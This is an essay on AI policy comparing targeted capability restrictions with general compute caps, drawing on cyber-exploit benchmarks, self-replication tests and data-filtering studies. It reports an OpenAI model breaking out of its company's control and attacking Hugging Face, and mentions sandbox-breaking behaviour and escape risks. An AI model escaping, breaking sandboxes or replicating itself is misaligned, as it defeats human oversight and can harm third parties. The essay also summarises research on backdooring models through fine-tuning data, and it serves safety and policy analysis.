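# Restricting particular dangerous AI capabilities compared with slowing AI through general limits on compute

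## What is being compared: slowing particular capabilities or slowing AI as a whole

There are two broad ways to delay dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). A *targeted restriction* delays or withholds one hazardous capability and leaves the rest of AI progress alone. For example, a company can remove virology from its language model's training text so that the model lacks the knowledge to help anyone engineer a virus. A *general compute brake* slows all AI progress by limiting the computing power ("compute") that developers can use, as when a legislature forbids any training run above a fixed size, whatever the model is for.

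If the virology filter works, hardly anyone outside virology notices it. The compute ceiling restricts maths tutors and cancer-screening models as well as systems that could help someone make a weapon, but lawmakers can set it without knowing in advance which capability will turn out to be dangerous. That matters because people want to restrict more than biological design. They also worry about cyber-offence (breaking into computer systems), autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running there) and automated AI research (AI systems building their successors). Each of these capabilities needs its own targeted restriction.

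### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The model learns subjects like chemistry and French together because both help it predict the next token. It stores both in the same set of weights, which complicates removing a single skill.

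The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. At *deployment*, the company puts the model into use, usually on its own servers, where users can send it questions but can't access the weights.

*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That much computation keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks, and a regulator can count those chips. Fine-tuning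 an existing model can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so a regulator has far less hardware to count.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download one of these *open-weight models*, run it on their own hardware and retrain it. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see how people use them, so screening users at deployment has no effect on those copies.

Most of the skills in dispute are also *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program can help an engineer patch it or a criminal break in. Knowing how a virus enters a cell is useful to vaccine designers as well as to people who want to cause harm.

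### Why the order of arrival matters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom largely accepted the objection that a delayed technology will arrive anyway. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, and that no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this would mean advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

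The order in which technologies arrive might matter a great deal. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. He also gives a current example: fully developed quantum computers will break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put quantum-proof encryption in place beforehand. They don't need to stop quantum computing if the new encryption is ready first.

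In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg (2022), turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. They list three kinds of technology worth speeding up: defences against the risky technology, safety features that modify it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal. The approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change when it arrives. They judge both to be "sometimes viable", and repeat that judgement in a later, retitled version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

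Foresight is the less reliable of the two. Sandberg recalls Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, the censors let him publish, and American engineers used a translation of his book in the stealth bomber project. Targeted restrictions depend on someone identifying the right capability to restrict, while a general limit on compute can work without that.

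Targeted restrictions and a general slowdown can both change the order in which technologies arrive, so differential development does not favour targeted restrictions outright. Targeted restrictions can delay AI-designed pathogens without delaying AI-designed vaccines. If a compute ceiling set all AI back by two years, it would delay both equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But it would allow two more years of progress on everything that does not depend on more powerful AI, including laws, screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, and much of the research into making AI safe, before either arrived.

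In 2002, Bostrom himself put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies to promote. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other dangers. So two people can fully accept the principle and still disagree about whether to slow AI as a whole or speed it up.

### Existence, spread and use

"Delaying a capability" can mean delaying its existence, so that no model has it; its spread, so that few people hold a model that has it; or its use, so that people who could reach such a model can't use the capability. A worldwide compute ceiling aims to delay existence. Filtering training data does too, but only in the models of developers who apply the filter. Securing weights against theft, or not publishing them, slows spread. Vetting customers and training a model to refuse certain requests limit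 use.

Past attempts to restrict particular technologies have had mixed results. Sandberg describes how the general secrets of nuclear weapons got out, but the engineering remained hard enough that governments could slow the weapons' spread by restricting raw materials and key components. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned the use of blinding laser weapons before they reached a battlefield. The US government's attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed, because algorithms and code are easy to share.

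Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed in cheap places that are hard to monitor and many people have strong reasons to get it. His cases are illustrations, not a systematic sample, and he adds that none of the bans was fully effective. AI fits this pattern awkwardly. Frontier pretraining needs infrastructure as conspicuous as a uranium plant, but a great many people want the product. After training, the product is a file, and restricting it is much more like restricting encryption code.

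One reason to act before a dangerous capability exists is that tests can find it only after the model has been built. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, makes this point in a 2026 podcast transcript about safety checkpoints, which are rules that stop a company from making a model more powerful once tests find a dangerous capability. By then, hackers could steal the model, or a capable enough model might try to escape. Acting late can still help, though. Sandbrink and his co-authors argue in the abstract of their original working paper that differential development can be useful even late in a harmful technology's diffusion. For example, stockpiling a vaccine makes sense however many people know how to make the virus.

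### Selectivity

To compare such different measures one needs a common yardstick. There is no standard one, but a simple ratio will do. Call it *selectivity*:

selectivity = delay to the hazard ÷ delay to the benefits

The score divides the delay to a hazard by the delay to beneficial uses. A general limit on compute that delays everything by two years scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1. A data filter that delays access to biological-weapons help by three years and vaccine research by three months scores 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12. A perfect targeted restriction delays only the hazard, so the denominator is zero and the score has no upper limit.

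The ratio can mislead on its own. A filter that harms no useful work but that someone undoes in a fortnight has perfect selectivity and almost no use, so the length of the delay matters too. A general brake can also score below 1. If medicine needs the largest models while some hazardous skill fits into a small one, a limit on model size delays the medicine but not the hazard. Some benefits also matter more than others. Delaying a better film recommender does little harm, but delaying the defence against the hazard uses up the time that the restriction was supposed to gain.

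A general limit on compute that stopped companies from building stronger models would delay the benefits of those models but let people keep using the ones they have. 80,000 Hours notes that many people take "slow down AI" to mean switching off ChatGPT, although companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and keep today's products running.

To score well and also delay the danger meaningfully, a targeted restriction must meet two conditions. The dangerous capability must be *separable* from general ability, so that it can be removed or withheld without losing useful skills. The restriction must also *last*, even though people who want the capability back can retrain the model or find the missing knowledge elsewhere. Sandberg's own summary gives some reason to doubt separability. He expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects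 are hard to predict and mix good with bad, and large language models are among the most general-purpose technologies. Separability has to be tested empirically, and the answer may well differ between virology and hacking.

If the feared hazard is a system that outthinks people at everything, only slowing general ability will delay it. The danger would be general ability itself, so there would be no separate capability to restrict.

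### The main positions

In a note that he labels as work in progress, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues for "surgical" limits on AI. He would restrict dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and subsidise helpful ones such as forecasting and policy analysis. He objects to plans that would place all frontier AI development under one international project, because they would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He says his approach could go wrong if the rules miss a dangerous capability or if third parties fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

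The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for hard caps on the computation that goes into AI systems and on how fast those systems run. In "How to not build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that people can copy software across borders for free, whereas advanced chips are scarce, expensive and countable. He concedes that compute caps are a blunt instrument, because compute is only "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and he would add strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous.

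The two proposals require different amounts of cooperation. A company can filter its own training data without anyone's permission, but if it caps its own compute, it mostly hands the lead to its rivals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes this distinction between individual and collective restraint, and he thinks the collective kind is less hopeless than people assume. In his example, which uses invented percentages, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country does better to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few benefits could justify. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does, and an agreement to go slowly can hold. Carlsmith admits that a government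 that doesn't believe in the risk would rush regardless.

Staff at the leading AI companies addressed the same problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for a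 slowdown now.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the letter's first day. The count had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and was 1,324 at the start of August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories were still a minority of the workforce. An early tally quoted by Mowshowitz, which used headcounts from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

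Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He sees little use in buying time for "security measures" against a superintelligence that improves itself. The letter also doesn't specify a method. Like MacAskill, the signatories fear one capability, automated AI research, but they want to be able to control the pace of all frontier AI development. Either a cap on training compute or a limit on how much of the research AI systems may do would fit their request.

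## Whether dangerous skills can be separated from general ability

A developer can restrict a dangerous skill selectively only if that skill requires something that other skills don't. Hacking requires several such things, such as knowing how a certain kind of memory error lets an outsider take over a program. But it also requires ordinary skill at reading code, making a plan and trying again when the plan fails. A developer can leave material on memory errors out of a model's training data, but the model must still be able to read code because many customers pay for that ability.

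### A two-part model of a skill

A simple formula captures the idea:

hazardous skill = (w × general ability) + special part

The weight *w* is how many points the skill rises when general ability rises by one point. The special part is whatever a model gains only from data or training on the hazardous subject. A developer can withhold the special part alone, but to reduce the rest of the skill, it would have to make the whole model worse.

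Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's general ability is 100 and rises by 10 points a year. Help with engineering viruses has a low weight on general ability (0.3) and a large special part (40 points), because it depends on a lot of specialist knowledge. The model's skill is then 0.3 × 100 + 40 = 70, which we assume is the level at which it becomes dangerous. If the developer withholds the special part, the skill falls to 30. General ability would have to reach about 233 to bring the skill back to 70, which would take about 13 years.

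Suppose hacking gives general ability a weight of 0.8 and has a special part of only 10 points. With general ability at 100, the skill is 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 90, which is the danger level. Withholding the special part lowers the skill to 80. General ability then has to rise only to 112.5 to bring the skill back to 90, which takes 15 months.

In both cases the delay follows from the same expression:

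delay = special part ÷ (w × yearly growth in general ability)

General limits on compute slow the growth of general ability, which makes a targeted restriction last longer. If they halved growth to 5 points a year, the restriction would last 30 months instead of 15. If a skill depends entirely on general ability, developers have nothing specific to withhold, and only slower general progress can keep the skill out of new models.

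Real skills are more complicated than this. A list of facts about viruses is useless to a model too weak to apply them, so the two parts may multiply rather than add. The special part may also come back after the developer removes it, because a user can supply the missing material or the model can work it out. Nobody has measured *w* for virology or hacking in units like these. Researchers have instead measured how closely scores on different tests correlate.

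### Benchmark scores rise together

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty on the same scale, much as exam designers compare pupils who sat different papers. The single capability number predicts a model's benchmark scores well, which it would not do if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

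Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches the same result with a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark in it had a positive weight, from graduate-level science questions to very hard mathematics, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A much weaker second pattern, barely distinguishable from noise, separated out models that were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and maths. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

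AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, even in different subjects. Epoch compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie performance across benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić in the same year, who found one.

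Those benchmarks measure useful skills, but an older analysis, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), included hazardous knowledge. It examined which safety tests measure anything other than general ability. Across 12 ordinary benchmarks, a single component accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models, and 78% among 27 models that had only been pretrained. *Safetywashing* then compared each chat model's general score with its score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security.

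General ability correlated very closely with hazardous knowledge, at 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because the team gave models higher scores for knowing less. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well, at 91.1%, 83.0% and 85.7%. For comparison, the team cites a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing.

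The same method found some traits that don't follow general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, had a weak negative correlation with general ability, between −28% and −43%. The method could therefore have shown hazardous knowledge to be a separate trait, but it didn't. The evidence is dated, though, because the strongest models in the sample were comparable to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from early 2024. The hazard test also measures what a model knows, and knowing about an attack is easier than carrying one out.

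### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between dangerous skills and general ability across models reflects how developers usually build them, and doesn't show that the two are inseparable. If every company trains on broad web text and uses more of it each year, knowledge of viruses and knowledge of history will rise together, even if a model could easily have had one without the other.

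The wide range of release dates also inflates the figures. Epoch notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings may differ much more between benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases.

Epoch's essay describes two worlds that would produce the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but companies pay to develop them all because customers want them all. In the formula, the deep world has high weights and small special parts, and the contingent world has the reverse. Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which were excellent at coding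 and unexceptional at advanced maths. It is more persuaded by the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though companies might spend that money even if the training generalised well.

The difference matters a great deal for targeted restrictions. A company in a contingent world could hold back hacking skill just by not funding training in it, but in a deep world the skill would emerge anyway. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone has to train a strong general model without hacking exercises and test how well it hacks.

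### Claude models without cyber training

Anthropic has tried to limit how well its general-purpose Opus models can carry out cyber-attacks. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and limited its release because of its skill at cyber-attack. Three Opus models followed, and Anthropic restrained the cyber training of each.

The attempt to separate dangerous skills from general ability went furthest with Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had experimented with reducing certain cyber capabilities during training while the rest of the model improved. Opus 4.7 scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about office documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* says its cyber ability stayed similar to that of Opus 4.6. A successful targeted restriction would produce this pattern. But there is no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the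 restriction to compare it with, so outsiders can't tell how much cyber skill the effort removed, or whether that generation would have gained much anyway.

Anthropic used a simpler method for its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It "intentionally avoided" training them on cyber tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026. Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes its test results and risks, reports that it was somewhat stronger than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests but substantially behind Mythos Preview. Opus 5, released eight weeks later on 24 July, improved far more.

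Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the comparison tests with its safeguards off, to measure the models' abilities without refusals affecting the results.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
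| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test of finding unknown flaws. The model gets one of about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to take control. ExploitBench gives the model one of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tests how far the model gets towards taking over the program. The Firefox test is similar. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry a simulated attack through many connected steps.

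Anthropic deliberately trained Opus 5 on no cyber tasks, yet it closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It closed less of the gap at building exploits: 75% on ExploitBench, 55% on Firefox and 31% on OSS-Fuzz, where the counts are small. In the two-part model, finding flaws seems to require almost no special skill beyond what any good programmer's training supplies, while building exploits may require substantial special skill.

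The comparison between the two Opus models is cleaner because Anthropic followed the same policy for both. Complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 between one release and the next. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, completed none, and its system card also attributes any cyber skill it has to general ability. None of the three models had cyber training, but their scores rose with general ability, and very steeply between the two Opus models.

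The policy is also narrow. Anthropic claims to have left out cyber tasks, but it does not claim to have removed security writing from Opus 5's pretraining data. It also trained the model hard on programming, and finding the cause of a crash is much the same work for a maintainer as for an attacker. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a company stops deliberately training hacking skills, which is a weaker restriction than filtering the data. Outsiders must also rely on Anthropic's account of what counted as a cyber task.

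### Attacking a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested an early version of Opus 5 on complete attacks and found a smaller gap. It uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where the model starts with some access and must reach a set goal through a long series of steps. Anthropic's system card reprints the results.

Opus 5 completed a range called The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, performing about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. No model had finished Doing Life, a newer range that adds basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one step further than either Mythos model had, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but got further on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview had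 finished Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they had access. It added that its test networks are small and that nobody defends them during the attack.

The weaknesses in these ranges are common ones, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker who can use those has less need to invent a difficult exploit and succeeds mostly by being organised and persistent. That probably explains how Opus 5 could trail Mythos 5 at exploits and still match it on the ranges. If so, Opus 5's weaker exploit skills would protect a well-defended browser much more than a small firm with old software.

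The institute saw the same pattern when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed on a par with Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that attack skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, without explicit training.

### Why the remaining gap is hard to interpret

Mythos 5's lead in exploits could come from cyber training or from other differences between it and Opus 5. Mythos 5 belongs to a separate line of models, and Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. Anthropic's launch post does not describe what cyber training Mythos 5 had.

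Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index gives some support to the simple reading. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely. If two models have equal general ability and one builds many more exploits, the difference should come from something specific to exploits.

However, a single average can hide a general skill that matters more for exploits than for most other tests. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 real vulnerabilities, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours, but Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when attempts ran longer. Anthropic also rates Mythos 5 as stronger at long, autonomous research projects in biology, and Opus 5's missing cyber training is unlikely to explain that. Part of Mythos 5's lead on exploits may come from being better at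 long tasks in general. Mowshowitz attributes only some of the lead to the missing cyber training, which seems about right.

Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. But Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model released on 22 September, two months after Opus 5, equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). In November, Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 on one measure, rediscovering 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities compared with 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), citing a footnote in the announcement, reports that the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other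 cyber tests.

Anthropic began its summary of Opus 5's cyber results by stating that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. Its summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. If the company kept to its policy, general progress supplied the missing exploit skill in two months. If it dropped the policy, the restriction lasted only as long as one company was willing to hold back. Either way, leaving out cyber training delayed only the hardest part of the work, and only by months. It sacrificed very few benefits, so its selectivity is high even though it gained almost no time.

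### Autonomous replication

Hacking involves exploits, which few people need, but autonomous replication requires almost no specialized skills. To copy itself to a new machine and keep running there, a model would have to rent or otherwise obtain computing power, move files, install software and keep a service going. Companies pay for AI agents that do these things every day. Withholding the few skills specific to replication would therefore achieve almost nothing.

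The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can replicate themselves by testing the ordinary skills that replication requires. *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the institute, divides replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did well at routine work with cloud services but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The team concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating, but that they could soon do so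 if they improved in those weak areas or had human help.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% for the leading models of 2023 to about 60% for those of 2025. The tests were simplified tasks in controlled settings, so 60% is not the chance that a model could replicate in the real world. But the rise came while companies were competing to build better coding agents, and none of them needed to train models to replicate for it to happen.

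Replication does have one weakness that a targeted restriction could use, which is that it fails if any of its stages fails. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages, it has about a 66% chance of completing all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reducing its chance at one stage to 10% lowers the overall chance to about 7%. A restriction therefore doesn't have to cover every ordinary skill involved, provided that it makes one unavoidable stage hard.

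Making self-replication difficult by changing the model itself is hard. A developer could try to keep the model ignorant of how cloud accounts work, but that would ruin it for many customers. It is easier to put obstacles outside the model, by securing its weights and having cloud companies check who rents their machines. Anthropic also includes self-replication among the tasks it uses to test whether the filters on Opus 5 can block harmful requests. These filters only work on copies that Anthropic runs itself, so they would not stop a model that had already escaped.

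### Automated AI research

MacAskill would prioritise restricting the ability to automate AI research. That ability consists largely of programming, mathematics and judging which experiments are worth running, and much of it seems to come with general progress. Anthropic rated Opus 5, its cheaper general-purpose model, as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than the later Mythos 5.1 on an internal test of diagnosing faults that Anthropic's engineers had previously solved.

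Some skill at AI research may still be separable from general ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model was markedly better than Opus 5 and Fable 5 at a contest in speeding up the training of a small language model, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it specifically for such tasks. It was still below expert level on open-ended research, which takes more judgement. If METR is right about the training, a company could hold back some research skill by not training models on well-defined research problems with clear scores. But models currently do best on this kind of research, and the companies that would have to give it up use these models to build their next ones.

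### Working out what was left out

All of this assumes that a model cannot work out what a developer withholds from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could infer a removed fact from hints scattered through the remaining data.

In one experiment, researchers replaced a city's name with a meaningless code number and fine-tuned a model on statements about how far the city was from other, named cities. No single statement identified the city, since many places lie a given distance from Madrid, but together the distances fit only one place. When asked afterwards, the model could say that the number stood for Paris and answer questions about the city, such as which country it was in. It had combined the distances during training, so it could do this without having them in its prompt or writing out any reasoning.

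The same effect appeared with other kinds of hidden fact. A model trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Another, trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, could write down the mathematical function connecting them. GPT-4, the larger model, did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable, especially when the hidden structure was complicated.

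Removing every document that states a fact from the training data may therefore not stop a model from learning the fact. However, the experiments made the inference easy, because the researchers supplied many hints in the same format, all pointing to the name of a capital city the model already knew well. Hints about how to make a pathogen more dangerous would be sparse and inconsistent. The model would also have to infer a long procedure, including practical details that nobody had written down, which is far harder than inferring a city's name.

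In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, for example that one person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. When asked where the first person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could combine the two facts if they wrote out their reasoning first. This weakness offers limited protection because today's leading models routinely reason in writing before they answer.

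In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner's music. The model began to answer as if it were Hitler. A filter that judges documents one at a time would have passed all 90, because no detail identified him by itself.

In the two-part model, this kind of inference lets general ability replace some of the special part. It works best for short facts that are hinted at in many places in the remaining training data, and much less well for long procedures that depend on rare data. A stronger AI model also needs fewer hints, so the same filter may leave a smaller gap in the next generation's knowledge.

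## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a language model during training

*Data filtering* means removing text on a hazardous subject from the training data so that the model never learns that subject. It relies on the model being unable to reconstruct a whole scientific literature from hints. The hazardous subject is called the *forget domain*, and everything the model should keep is the *retain domain*. In the two-part model of a skill, filtering is meant to withhold the special part and leave general ability alone.

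Filtering training data is popular with people who worry about open-weight models, because it happens before there are any weights to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences now available. The evidence for that comes mostly from a few experiments in which researchers compared models trained from scratch with and without certain text.

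### How filtering works

The developer first has to decide what the model should not know, which is hard for a dual-use subject such as biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by using the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions stop short of truly dangerous knowledge. They admit that a company drawing the line for a real product would face unclear cases.

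The next step is to label the training text. A modern collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the labelling. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the forget domain. A simple program then searched the whole collection for those terms and approved the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell biothreat text from ordinary biology. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

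The developer then removes the labelled text. The team's strong filter discarded every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the more specialised text used at the end of training. A weaker filter used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the specialised text, and so removed only 5.0% of it.

The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison. For the models trained on filtered data, it used some of the remaining text twice so that all the models had the same amount of training.

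Finally, the developer tests the model's hazardous knowledge and its general abilities. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version that hid the options from the model and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored near chance on this version. The team saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

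### Missed text and wrongly removed text

Every filter misses some hazardous text and removes some harmless text. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 98% recall and 44% precision. If a collection contained 1,000 hazardous documents, a filter with those rates would remove 980 of them along with about 1,250 harmless ones, and leave 20 in the training data. A developer who sets the filter to catch more of those 20 will lose more harmless documents.

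The harmless documents that a filter removes are mostly about neighbouring subjects, so filtering mainly harms the model's knowledge of those subjects. Shilov and colleagues measured this harm by trying to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because those contain some biology.

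The two filters reduced performance on biology by about the same amount. The weakly filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 95% less computation, and the strictly filtered model did as well as one trained with 96% less. On neighbouring subjects, the equivalent loss was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. The strict filter therefore did a great deal of damage to medicine and chemistry while reducing biology performance only slightly more than the weak one. Both filtered models were better than the unfiltered one at history and culture, because the freed-up training time went to those subjects.

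One way to reduce the damage is to filter smaller pieces of text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) labelled individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to show real dangerous capabilities. They aimed to remove the models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology.

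Rathi and Radford used a tool that identifies which internal features of an existing model respond to medical content. They labeled the tokens that activate those features, then trained a small classifier that takes little compute to reproduce the labels. They tested two filtering methods, *loss masking* and *removal*. In loss masking, medical tokens stay in the new model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal does the same masking and also replaces each medical token in the input with a blank placeholder.

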